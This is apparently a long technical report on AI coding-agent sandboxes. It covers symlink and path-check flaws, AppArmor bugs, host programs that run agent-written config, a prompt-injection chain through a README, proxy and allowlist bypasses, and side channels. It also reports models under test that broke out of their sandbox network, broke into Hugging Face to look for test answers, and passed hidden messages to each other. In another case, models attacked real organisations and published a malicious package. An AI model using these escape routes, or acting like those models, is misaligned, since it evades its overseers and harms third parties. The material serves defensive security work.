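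Suppose the workspace is /work/repo, and the tests create a link there named notes that points to the developer's SSH folder, /home/dev/.ssh. If the tests try to write through the link, the kernel follows it and blocks the write. But the agent's file-editing tool runs outside the sandbox and does its own checks. When the model calls it to edit /work/repo/notes/config, the tool may approve the request because the path begins with /work/repo. The kernel then follows the link and allows the write to the SSH folder, because the tool has the developer's full rights. Plaskett lists published flaws in Claude Code and Cursor, one in each, in which a link led to writes outside the workspace.

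The tool has to find out where the path really leads before it compares anything:

1. **Resolve the path one part at a time.** The tool must follow each link where it occurs, and only then apply any ".." that comes after it. If it shortens the text first, /work/repo/notes/../list becomes /work/repo/list and looks harmless. The kernel, which follows the link first, arrives at /home/dev/list.
2. **Compare whole folder names.** The path /work/repo-private begins with the same characters as /work/repo but is a different folder. An early version of Claude Code had a flaw of this type.
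3. **Refuse if the path cannot be resolved.** A new file has no path to resolve yet, so the tool should resolve its parent folder and decline to follow a link at the final name. If the tool falls back on the original text, it loses the protection. The title of the Cursor advisory mentions exactly this combination of a link and a failed resolution.
4. **Open the file through a handle to the checked folder.** Otherwise the tests can replace a folder with a link between the check and the write, as in the NVIDIA flaw.

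The paths in a profile need to account for symbolic links. On macOS, /tmp is a link to /private/tmp, and Claude Code's profile lists its temporary folder under both names. A rule that blocked a folder only by its /tmp path might never match the path the kernel checks.

### Flaws in the enforcer itself

A correct profile can still fail if the code that enforces it has flaws. In March 2026 Qualys disclosed CrackArmor, a group of nine flaws in AppArmor. They affect kernels from version 4.11, released in 2017, wherever AppArmor is active. Qualys estimates that this includes more than 12.6 million business systems.

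The central flaw is a confused deputy. Administrators load, replace and remove AppArmor profiles by writing to special files, which an ordinary user should not be able to do. Abbasi explains in *CrackArmor* that such a user could get a trusted program with root privileges to write to these files. AppArmor then accepted the user's policy because the request came from a privileged process.

A user who controlled the policy could load a profile for an ordinary program that lifted Ubuntu's limit on user namespaces, or a profile for the remote-login service that locked everyone out. Removing a deeply nested profile could crash the machine. A stricter profile could also lead to root access, because some programs start with high privileges and then drop them. If a profile denied sudo the capability it needed to drop them, sudo could run another program as root. The user could also gain root through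 further memory errors in the code that reads profiles.

Abbasi stresses that the errors are in AppArmor's implementation and do not discredit mandatory access control as a model. That is fair, and neither macOS nor systems that use SELinux were affected. Defenders still face a risk, though, because a security module is kernel code with full privileges and so adds to the attack surface of the sandbox it enforces.

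Fixing the flaws requires a kernel update and a restart. Updating sudo and the package that contains su, another program for switching users, blocks some of the attack routes but doesn't replace the kernel fix, according to the University of Toronto's *Vulnerability advisory CrackArmor* (2026). The university also advises administrators to watch for unexpected writes to AppArmor's policy files and to confirm that the profiles of important services are still loaded. Like Dirty Frag, the flaws at first had no CVE numbers for scanners to search for. By 1 April the kernel project had assigned eleven, one for each patch.

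In the running example, the no_new_privs flag keeps su and sudo from gaining root's privileges when the tests start them. This protection does not depend on AppArmor and should close the published route through those programs. Hooks and local tool servers outside the sandbox run without the flag, so a malicious one could still use that route on an unpatched host.

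## Host programs that act on what the sandbox wrote

The sandbox leaves the workspace writable so that the developer can use the agent's work, and programs on the host read the files there. Some of these programs run commands from certain files. A tool process can write such a file without exceeding its permissions, but the host program, acting as a confused deputy, then runs the command with the developer's full access.

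### From a README to a command on the host

In the running example, the chain could look like this:

1. **Text.** The repository's README contains a hidden instruction to create a task file for the developer's editor.
2. **Agent.** The model treats the instruction as part of its job and requests a shell command that creates the file.
3. **File.** The kernel allows the write because the file is in the workspace.
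4. **Host program.** The editor, which runs outside the sandbox, reads the file when the developer next opens the folder.
5. **Effect.** The editor runs the command in the file under the developer's account.

The policy's statement about running programs is now false, even though the kernel enforced every rule correctly. The effect may come days after the session, and the sandbox's logs would show only an ordinary write. A malicious test can write the file itself, without the model.

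The repository could also have contained the task file from the start. Many editors and agents guard against this by asking whether the user trusts a newly opened folder. But if the answer applies to the whole folder, it also covers files the agent adds later.

### Pillar's seven findings

The flaws in Antigravity's Seatbelt profile and in Cursor's rule for Git folders are among a series of seven findings that Cohen and colleagues published for Pillar in July 2026. The findings cover Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and two Google products, Antigravity and the terminal agent Gemini CLI. Cohen and colleagues sort them into four failure modes: sandbox profiles that allow actions by default, workspace configuration that works as code, lists of "safe" commands that check only the command's name, and privileged services outside the sandbox.

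| Agent | What acted outside the sandbox | Failure mode | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | macOS Launch Services | Allow by default | Lower severity rating |
| Antigravity | Editor's task runner | Configuration as code | Lower severity rating |
| Cursor | Hook runner | Configuration as code | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Python extension | Configuration as code | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
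| Cursor | Git integration | Configuration as code | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI | Git commands approved by name | Name-based list | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI | Docker's background service | Privileged service | Fixed in Cursor only |

The last row differs from the series' overview, which lists the Docker finding simply as fixed. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* also reported it as resolved. But only Cursor changed its product in response, according to the detailed account in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* (Lisichkin, 2026). The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google patched neither Antigravity flaw.

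Pillar sells a product that monitors how host programs use files written by agents, so it benefits if customers see this as the main danger. Its findings are well supported, since Cursor and OpenAI fixed several of the flaws and OpenAI paid bounties. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber had earlier found the same pattern in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which they reported in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind. Part 1* in April 2026. Their employer, Cymulate, sells security testing. Pillar's commercial interest is more reason to be cautious about its preferred remedy than about its findings.

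### Editor tasks, hooks and settings

Projects often include configuration that an editor uses to build, test or start the software. In Antigravity, the agent could write a task file that the editor later ran automatically. Unlike the Seatbelt attack, this one bypassed Secure Mode.

Cursor ran hooks from a settings file in Claude Code's format without asking the user for specific approval. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, a malicious workspace or a file created by the agent could define commands that ran when the agent finished a turn. A Cursor user reviewing the project had little reason to suspect another product's settings file.

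Codex has a setting that names a program to run after each turn, for example to show a desktop notification, and it ran this program outside the sandbox. Kalendarov and colleagues found that when a project had no configuration folder, Codex's file-writing tool could create one without approval. Settings written there took effect at the next start and could also turn the sandbox off. OpenAI closed the report as informational, saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to the configuration file required approval. The researchers replied that no approval prompt appeared when the folder was missing, as it is in most new projects, but they received no substantive answer.

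OpenAI's first argument is weak for the same reason as Google's case for downgrading the Antigravity flaw: it addresses only how an attacker gets in. The researchers' demonstration contradicts the second argument. The same researchers had reported that Claude Code left its settings.json file unprotected because of the same mistake about missing files, and Anthropic fixed that flaw in 16 days.

In Gemini CLI, a sandboxed process could write to the user's personal configuration folder, so a malicious change applied to later sessions in every project. On Linux and Windows, the folder also held the user's Google login token, which the process could read and send elsewhere. Google had neither fixed nor formally assessed these flaws when the researchers published them after 90 days.

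### Programs that run while the editor looks around

Cursor includes a Python extension that searches a workspace for virtual environments, which are folders with their own Python interpreter and packages. The extension runs each interpreter it finds to check its version. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail*, an agent in Cursor's macOS sandbox could replace an interpreter with its own program, and the extension would then run that program on the host.

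The extension recognises an environment by its files, not its folder's name, so blocking writes to folders with the usual environment names would not have fixed this. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 3*, proposes either turning off automatic discovery or denying writes to the files that make up an environment. Without automatic discovery, developers have to select the interpreter themselves. Denying the writes is more disruptive, because creating an environment and installing packages is often an agent's first step in a Python project.

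During routine work, Git also starts helper programs, such as one that reports which files have changed. An editor's Git integration runs Git in the background, so this can happen without the developer typing a command. One such helper played a part in both Cursor's flaw with Git folder names and Claude Code's flaw with worktrees. In MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the public record of the worktree flaw, CISA rates the possible technical impact as total but lists no exploitation as of 29 June.

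### Local services that accept requests

Some host programs take requests directly from the sandbox instead of through a file. Docker's background service, for example, takes them through its control socket. Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI all used macOS sandbox profiles that deny by default, but such profiles don't limit what Docker does in response to a request.

The attack that Lisichkin reported needed Docker Desktop and network access for the agent, because macOS counts a connection to a Unix socket as a network operation. It gave the agent read and write access to the user's home folder. The three vendors responded differently:

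- **Cursor** rated the flaw high and fixed it.
- **OpenAI** agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but assigned no CVE. Its current permissions deny access to Unix sockets unless the user allows a particular one.
- **Google's Gemini CLI team** replied that its documentation already described the risk.

OpenAI's answer is reasonable for users who keep the default. But a developer who wants the agent to build container images may allow this socket, perhaps without realising that doing so gives the agent access to the rest of the machine.

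Docker is the best-known example. Another is WSL2, the version of WSL that Claude Code's sandbox supports, where Linux programs start Windows programs through a Unix socket. Anthropic notes that blocking this socket requires installing the optional seccomp filter. Without the filter, a command confined on the Linux side may be able to start a program on the Windows side. Package managers, language servers and local databases can also act on behalf of a sandboxed command if they accept requests from the sandbox.

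An agent that needs containers can instead run in a virtual machine with its own Docker service. Anthropic lists Docker Sandboxes as one product that provides this. The agent can then misuse only the service inside the virtual machine, but the developer has to maintain a second set of images and containers.

### Commands exempted by name

Some agents keep a list of commands that can run without approval or outside the sandbox. Either kind of list is risky if it identifies commands by name, because the same program can do very different things depending on its arguments and the files it reads.

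Codex automatically approved several Git commands that normally only display information. According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, Codex did not check the arguments, some of which make these commands write files or start other programs. Since version 0.95.0, it has checked them and asked for approval unless the command only reads.

Checking arguments also assumes that the checker and the shell interpret the text the same way. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that Codex had classified certain PowerShell commands as safe because its parser handled one special symbol differently from PowerShell. An attacker could exploit this through a prepared repository.

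Lists of commands that run outside the sandbox often include container tools, which may not work inside it. Snowflake's documentation for another coding agent, *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, gives `docker` and `kubectl`, a tool for managing container clusters, as examples. Claude Code has a similar list but applies it strictly. Every command in a line must match an entry, and a redirect to a file or a change of folder keeps the whole line in the sandbox.

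These rules don't solve the problem of files that the agent can change. If a user exempts `docker compose`, which starts containers described in a project file, from the sandbox, the agent can edit that file and then run the command with the user's full access. Exempting an interpreter or a script in the workspace carries the same risk. If a tool fails only because it needs access to one more folder or domain, Anthropic suggests granting that access and keeping the tool sandboxed.

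A repository's own settings can also add exemptions in Claude Code. The program ignores those exemptions if the user or an administrator has turned off unsandboxed retries through centrally managed settings or a start-up option.

### When the agent program is the deputy

CVE-2026-39861 allowed a sandboxed command and Claude Code's own process, which runs outside the sandbox, to write outside the workspace together. According to the advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Claude Code*, the command could create a symbolic link in the workspace that pointed outside it, but the sandbox would not let the command write through the link. Claude Code's process would not write outside the workspace on its own either, but when it wrote to a path that passed through the link, it followed the link and changed the file outside without asking the user.

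The design failed because each part's restrictions worked only if the other part could not change where a path led. Testing either part alone would not have revealed the flaw. To exploit it reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted text into the model's context that would make the agent run code in the sandbox. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) lists all versions before 2.1.64 as affected.

Cursor's sandbox launcher had a related flaw. It gave each command write access to the command's working directory, but the agent could choose a directory outside the workspace. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) describes how the agent could then overwrite Cursor's sandbox helper, so that later commands ran without a sandbox. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0. Launchers should compute the sandbox boundary from values that the agent and its commands cannot set.

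### Configuration read before consent

A host program can also act on a repository's files before the agent has done anything. The three Claude Code flaws that let a project run code before the trust prompt worked this way, and opening a colleague's proposed change for review could trigger one. Anthropic now advises developers of similar tools to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting local connections as suspiciously as a request from the internet.

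Codex had this problem too. It loaded a project's environment and configuration files without confirmation, and these could define a tool server whose start command ran immediately, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026). Check Point Research reported the flaw on 7 August 2025. OpenAI released a fix 13 days later in version 0.23.0, which stopped projects from redirecting Codex to a configuration folder they chose. GitLab's advisory still lists 0.23.0 as affected, so administrators should require a later version.

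On Windows, Gemini CLI could run a program from the workspace while looking for the container engine that would create its sandbox. Kalendarov and colleagues traced this to a search that included the project folder and did not require the engine's full path. Asking the agent to use a sandbox therefore triggered the attack, and the sandbox never started.

### What each repair costs

**Protecting configuration files** is the easiest repair. When a user runs the whole agent in Anthropic's standalone runtime, the runtime blocks writes to several sensitive paths at the top of the project, including Git's hooks and configuration. This makes some normal tasks fail, such as adding a remote repository or running an install script that sets up Git hooks. Users can set an option to allow changes to Git's configuration, but this also reopens the escape route through Git's helpers.

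The protection is also incomplete on Linux, where the runtime builds its list once at launch. Anthropic says the list doesn't cover anything the session creates afterwards, such as a newly cloned repository. A list of paths can't protect against a host program that the list's writer didn't know about, as the Python extension showed.

**Running helpers under the same sandbox** is a stronger fix, because a helper that acts on a malicious file then has no more access than the agent. Anthropic's runtime can wrap a single tool server or the whole agent with little setup, while a container takes more work and a virtual machine takes the most. But helpers that need other programs on the machine may stop working. Anthropic first ran local tool servers inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, then moved them out because they were harder to audit there, broke when the virtual machine changed, and could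 not reach local processes such as databases. The move deliberately gave up isolation for compatibility and left administrators to decide which servers to allow.

The developer's editor and terminal often run outside the sandbox too. A development container that includes the editor's extensions can confine more of these tools, but the files become dangerous again when the developer opens the same folder directly on the host.

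**Tracking which files the agent wrote** would let a host program treat those files differently from the developer's own. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording whether a file came from the user, the repository or the agent, and logging when a program outside the sandbox runs it. The log could reveal a host program that nobody had listed as acting on the agent's files, but logging alone doesn't stop the command. Blocking every such file would disrupt normal work, because developers use agents to write code they will later run. The record also has to survive copying, renaming and, as Antigravity's Seatbelt flaw showed, filesystems that cannot store it. Pillar's product offers such tracking, but the series gives no rates of missed attacks or false alarms for it.

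**Reviewing changes before the host uses them** can catch malicious files of any type, if the reviewer sees them in time. Editors often read new files within moments, so the agent should work on a separate copy that the developer's editor doesn't open. The usual Git diff also omits Git's own configuration and hooks, as well as virtual environments, which most projects tell Git to ignore. A developer can avoid importing these files by fetching only the agent's commits into a clean repository, since Git doesn't transfer hooks or configuration with commits. Task files and build scripts in the commits still need review.

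Reviewing every change takes time, and long sessions produce more changes than most people will read carefully. A narrower rule would require approval only for changes to files that a host program may execute. This produces fewer prompts but again requires a complete list of such files.

For the running example, the best tradeoff is to give the agent a separate copy of the repository in a container or virtual machine that has no access to host services, and to let only reviewed commits return to the host. The developer can no longer edit live alongside the agent and waits longer for each result. A developer who cannot accept that delay should at least protect the known configuration paths, block local sockets, and turn off automatic tasks and interpreter discovery in the editor.

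## Network limits and permitted services

The network proxy is also a host program that acts on requests from the sandbox, but the running example connects it on purpose because the tests need packages and the proxy is their only route to the internet. Whether the tests can exchange data only with approved parties depends on the proxy's code, its list of permitted destinations, and what the listed services do with a request.

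Without network limits, even a strong sandbox protects little. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, from the cloud hosting company Vercel, points out that code with open network access can send out everything it can read without escaping the sandbox. Vercel sells a sandbox with network limits, but the point applies to any sandbox that contains data worth stealing.

### One request from the tests to a package server

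Suppose the list contains only packages.example.org, and the package manager needs a library from that site.

1. **Reaching the proxy.** The package manager's settings point it to the relay on the loopback device, which passes the request to the proxy. A program that ignores these settings and tries to connect directly gets an error.
2. **Policy check.** The request names a host and a port, and the proxy compares the host name with the list. An entry can be an exact name or a wildcard such as *.example.org, which covers every name with that ending.
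3. **Name lookup.** If the name matches, the proxy asks DNS, the internet's directory of host names, for the numeric address.
4. **Connection.** The proxy connects to that address and copies data in both directions. Most such traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy sees the host name but not the page, the account or the file.

The proxy has to check a request against the policy before the domain name is looked up. A lookup carries the requested name to whoever runs that domain's name server, and a program can hide data in the name. If the tests can look up names themselves, data can leave before the proxy has checked anything. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) demonstrated such a leak from the sandbox of AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. Claude Code had a related flaw before it had a sandbox (CVE-2025-55284). It ran several network diagnostic commands that look up names,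 such as ping, without asking the user. The security blog Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it within eleven days.

According to Vercel's documentation, its sandbox allows unrestricted internet access by default but has a mode that blocks all traffic, including DNS lookups.

The proxy should also check the address that a permitted domain name resolves to. The domain's owner chooses that address and could point the name at the host or the company's internal network, so the proxy should refuse addresses in either place.

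### An empty list that permitted everything

Claude Code's sandbox runtime once left the network open when a policy listed no allowed domains (CVE-2025-66479), because it treated the empty allowlist as permission to connect to any domain. An empty allowlist must block all domains.

Claude Code had the flaw from the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025 until 26 November, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. Users were unlikely to notice it because nothing stopped working.

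GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) scores the flaw at only 2.3 out of 10. The score is based on the assumptions that an attacker needs high privileges and can obtain only limited confidential data. Neither fits a coding agent, where the attacker's code may already be running in the sandbox and can send out any file the sandbox lets it read. Anthropic registered the flaw for the runtime library, not for Claude Code itself. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, objected that most Claude Code users have never heard of that library and so had no warning that their sandbox had been open.

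### One host name, two readings

Guan had found a second flaw in the same proxy. It affected policies that permit every name under a trusted domain, such as *.google.com. The filter checked the end of the requested name, but the operating system, which made the connection, stopped reading at a special character in the middle. An attacker could therefore write a name that passed the filter but led to the attacker's own server.

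The proxy's design relied on both components reading the host name the same way. Codex had a similar flaw, as it parsed PowerShell commands differently from PowerShell itself. A proxy can avoid the problem by rejecting host names that contain invalid characters, then using the same parsed name for both the check and the connection.

This flaw lasted more than five months. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team had found it and shipped the fix in version 2.1.88 on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan's report. Guan dates the fix to version 2.1.90, so that version is the safer minimum for administrators to require. Guan complained that Anthropic assigned no CVE number and left the flaw out of its release notes. An administrator who updates only in response to published CVEs would have kept the vulnerable version.

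### An approved server that contacts another server

Even when the proxy reads every name correctly, an approved server may pass data on. In October 2026 the security start-up AIR reported such a leak in Vercel Sandbox, which runs code in virtual machines and lets users list the domains each one may contact. According to *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026), a program in the sandbox could send a specially made digital certificate to a listed server, which would then contact the attacker's server. This probably happens because certificates can contain addresses where the recipient can look up information needed to check them.

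The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server, so its records showed only permitted traffic. The policy relied on data sent to an approved server staying there. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman called the leak very hard to patch and said Vercel did not yet know how to fix it. AIR had found no evidence of attacks but could not rule them out. The flaw appears to be old, so it was probably present in August, when Vercel invited researchers to defeat the sandbox's firewall as part of the $1 million challenge described in ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*.

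### A permitted domain grants every function it offers

An attacker may not need a second server if the approved one accepts uploads. In the Claude Cowork theft, Anthropic's file service accepted uploads made with an access key that the attacker supplied. Anthropic had thought of the list of approved domains as a filter on destinations, but now describes each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that a program allowed to contact a domain can use every function the domain offers. Permitting Anthropic's domain so that Cowork could reach the model also permitted uploads to any Anthropic account.

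Many domains that a coding agent needs accept uploads as well as serving downloads. A code-hosting site may accept new repositories and comments, and a package registry accepts new packages. Listing exact host names helps where a service gives each function or customer its own host name. With some storage services, for example, a list can permit a single customer's storage area. A wildcard for the whole service would also permit an area that belongs to the attacker.

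Anthropic's fix adds a second proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that intercepts and inspects each request to Anthropic's domain. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for the session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere, which prevents the kind of onward request that AIR found at Vercel.

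Anthropic could not make this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program. The request's origin can be identified only inside the virtual machine. But the code that a proxy restricts may be able to reach the proxy if both run in the virtual machine, and a process that gained root there might be able to bypass it. The fix also covers only one service, so every other domain on a list of permitted domains needs its own rules, written by someone who knows what the service can do.

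The virtual machine software, gVisor and seccomp had proved dependable across Anthropic's products, but the proxy Anthropic had written itself failed. Anthropic also takes this as a lesson about where to look for flaws.

### A proxy that holds the keys

A proxy can also keep credentials out of the sandbox. It stores a service's access key on the host and adds the key to each request for that service, so code in the sandbox can use the service but cannot read the key. But if an attacker can change where a request goes, the proxy can be tricked into sending the key to the wrong destination, which is known as a confused deputy problem.

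Until 30 November 2026, a flaw in Docker Sandboxes (CVE-2026-136998) could expose developers' API keys. When developers install a kit, an add-on for an agent that may come from a third party, they approve the domains it will use. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that Docker recorded these domains but did not check later runs against them. A malicious update to the kit could redirect requests to the attacker's server, and Docker would send the real key there without asking for approval again. Docker did not log that it had added the key, so the traffic looked legitimate.

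The developer had approved one version of the kit, but Docker extended that approval to every later version. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic. Version 0.43.0 introduced it and version 0.55.0 fixed it. Updating does not protect a key that has already leaked, so users who find suspicious activity should replace their keys. Even with this flaw, the design was safer than putting keys in the sandbox, where any malicious package could have read them even without a kit.

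### Why the model could not prevent a theft

Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs of Anthropic's phishing exercise. Every run used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how often such attacks succeed in general.

Anthropic reports much lower success rates for prompt injection on a benchmark from the company Gray Swan. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. The two results are not strictly comparable, but much of the gap is probably because the user had entered the instructions in the exercise. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

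Two limits outside the model could have stopped the theft, however the model judged the request. A mount that hid the credentials would have left nothing to send, and a proxy that refused the outside address would have blocked the transfer. Hiding the credentials is more reliable, because an attacker may be able to use an address that the proxy permits, as the Cowork theft showed.

### A package service with its own internet access

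Instead of permitting public registries, a team can run an internal service that fetches packages and keeps copies of them. OpenAI used one in the environment where it tests its models' hacking skills. According to OpenAI (2026), the sandboxes could use the network only to install packages through this service. In July 2026, models under test found a previously unknown flaw in the service, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test.

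OpenAI had assumed that a sandbox could use the service only to install packages. But the service had internet access, which the sandboxes lacked, so a model could reach the internet through any flaw that let it control the service's requests. The service also accepted data from the sandboxes, so sandboxes with no direct connection to each other could exchange data through it. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been using it to leave messages for each other since May. They didn't need a flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the service.

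OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July after discovering that someone had gained administrator control of it. By the next day, OpenAI had blocked the vulnerable functions, removed the shared credentials from new runs, and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July. From 8 July, agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same service.

The models could still reach the service after the first repair, and the test gave them a strong reason to keep trying. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

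OpenAI has since removed the package service from this environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines with two independent sets of network limits, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. The new limits also cover indirect routes to the internet through other services.

### A test network that was never closed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models' prompts stated that they had no internet access, but the connection was open after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests, so the models did not need a flaw to leave the test environment. In one case,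 a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in runs that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's September assessment.

Everyone involved had assumed the network was closed, as described, and nobody had tested it. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised this view in September because the models had acted recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the network had been closed as intended. These views are compatible because a closed network would have stopped the models whatever their reasoning, while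 more cautious models would have done less harm even on an open network.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. The company now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, allow connections only to the model's own interface, and keep the access keys for that interface outside the sandbox. Testers should verify this configuration before every evaluation.

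Prompts should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than say that it has no access. If the network is open by mistake, being told there is no access gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

### Choosing what to permit

For the running example, the safest choice is to install the packages first and close the network before the tests start. Vercel says its sandbox allows this within one session because users can change the network policy while the sandbox is running. Packages can run their own scripts during installation, when the network is still open, so the developer should install them before adding private code or credentials to the sandbox.

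If the tests need a live service, the developer should permit its exact host name and give the tests a separate account with as few rights as possible. The tests could still upload data to an attacker's account on the same service unless a proxy also checks the credentials in each request. For an internal service, the developer should assume that the tests may gain access to everything the service can reach. Blocking all network access removes these routes, but information can still leak through timing or shared hardware.

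## Side channels through shared hardware and kernel state

A test run with no network connection still shares a processor, memory and a kernel with the other programs on the machine. The speed of these shared parts depends on how other programs have just used them, so a process can learn about those programs by measuring small delays. Mounts, filters and profiles do little to prevent this, because the process only times its own permitted work.

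A tool process may use a side channel to infer a secret that the policy bars it from reading, such as a key in the memory of the developer's SSH program. Two processes that an attacker controls may also pass data to each other through a covert channel, even if the policy allows no connection between them. Covert channels are easier to build than side channels because the sender can slow down, repeat data and correct errors, while a side channel's victim leaks data only by accident.

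If an attacker's code infers a key during a test run but cannot reach the internet, it still has to pass the key to a program that can, such as a malicious tool server outside the sandbox.

A side channel usually leaks information but gives an attacker no control by itself. The Linux kernel documentation's *Spectre Side Channels* describes Spectre attacks, the best-known family, as inferring data in memory without modifying it. An attacker gains control only if the leaked data, such as a password or an access key, grants access to something else.

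### Cache timing

Main memory is slow, so a processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast cache. Programs on the same processor share parts of this cache, and Neela (2025), in *Side-Channel Attacks on The OS Page Cache*, gives that sharing as the reason cache attacks work. An attack has three stages:

1. **Prepare.** The attacker brings part of the cache into a known state, for example by filling it with its own data.
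2. **Wait.** The victim runs and loads whatever data it needs, which changes that state.
3. **Measure.** The attacker times its own memory accesses. A fast or slow access shows whether the victim used that part of the cache.

The measurement shows which memory the victim used but not what the memory contained. An attacker can still learn about a secret if it affects which memory the victim uses, as when an encryption program looks up a table entry chosen by part of its key. Programmers can avoid such lookups in encryption software, but this isn't realistic for ordinary programs.

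### Speculative execution and Spectre

A processor often reaches a branch in a program before it has computed which way the program will go. It predicts the outcome, carries on, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong, but the discarded work leaves traces in the processor's cache. Schwarzl and Pedersen, in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, compare these traces to the footprints a hiker leaves in the mud before turning back from a wrong path.

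Spectre attacks, first published in 2018, exploit those traces. The attacker causes the processor to make a wrong prediction in code that can access a secret. Before the processor corrects the error, that code reads the secret and loads a memory location that depends on the secret's value. The processor discards the result, but the location stays in the cache, where the attacker can find it by timing. Cache timing can therefore reveal what a program's memory contains, as well as which memory the program used.

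In Spectre variant 1, the processor mispredicts whether a condition holds, such as a check that a position is within a list. In variant 2, it mispredicts the destination of a jump. Many processors run two threads on each core. According to Linux kernel documentation, a malicious program on one thread may influence the predictions made for a program on the other, then measure the traces they leave. The attack can work even if the victim's code has no ordinary bugs, so auditing that code for memory errors does not rule it out.

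### Frozen clocks at Cloudflare

Cloudflare Workers runs JavaScript programs for thousands of customers in a single operating-system process. To hinder Spectre attacks, Cloudflare froze each program's clock while the program was computing, barred programs from starting a second thread, which could serve as a clock, and moved suspicious programs into separate processes.

*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that got around these measures by using a server elsewhere as its clock and enlarging each delay until it stood out from the network noise. The program read a login token from another program at up to 12 bits a second with 99.16% accuracy, compared with 2 bits a minute in an attack from 2021. At these rates, reading a 256-bit key takes about 21 seconds instead of more than two hours. Both programs in the experiment belonged to the researchers.

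The test conditions favoured the attack. According to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026), the researchers measured the leak rate at night, when the servers were only 10 to 25% busy. Higher load slowed the leak but did not stop it. Cloudflare's detector also acted only after a program had finished, and the attacking program could run for more than 20 hours.

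Cloudflare has since improved the detector and assigned hardware protection keys to each program's memory. Schwarzl and Pedersen say that neither the keys nor Cloudflare's other new memory protection is a complete defense against Spectre. They also say they found no sign of real attacks in the past three years.

Unlike a Cloudflare program, a coding agent's tool process can run native code with a precise clock, which makes timing measurements easier. But it also runs in a separate process from its victims, so a stronger boundary protects their memory.

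### Attacks across virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel but runs on a shared processor. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape (CVE-2025-40300), an attack from a virtual machine on QEMU, the host program that imitates the virtual machine's devices. *VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026) attributes the attack to incomplete isolation of the branch predictor, the part of the processor that guesses which instructions will run next. Existing defences cleared the predictor when the host switched from one program to another. But QEMU can run straight after the virtual machine without such a switch, and it then uses predictions that the virtual machine has influenced.

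The attack affects every generation of AMD's Zen processors up to Zen 5. It also affects several Intel generations, which the list quoted by Solar Designer (2025) in *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape* gives as Skylake parts without a newer hardware defence, Cascade Lake, and Alder Lake and later. The Xen virtualisation system is not affected because its virtual machines communicate with the host differently.

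VMScape leaked 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 processor. OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that extracting a disk encryption key took about 18 minutes. A 32-byte key would leak in one second at that rate, so the attack probably spent most of that time finding the key in memory. Daily Security Review's *VMScape Attack Bypasses Hypervisor Isolation on AMD and Intel CPUs* reports 98.7% accuracy per byte but only a 43% success rate for the complete attack. The low success rate matters little if the attacker can retry.

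The VMScape fix clears the branch predictor before QEMU runs after a potentially hostile virtual machine. It typically reduces performance by about 1%, according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*, but administrators had to hear about it before they could apply it. The flaw did not come up on the oss-security mailing list until two months after its disclosure. Solar Designer notes that processor flaws often reach the list only indirectly, through Xen's advisories, and there was no advisory for VMScape because it did not affect Xen.

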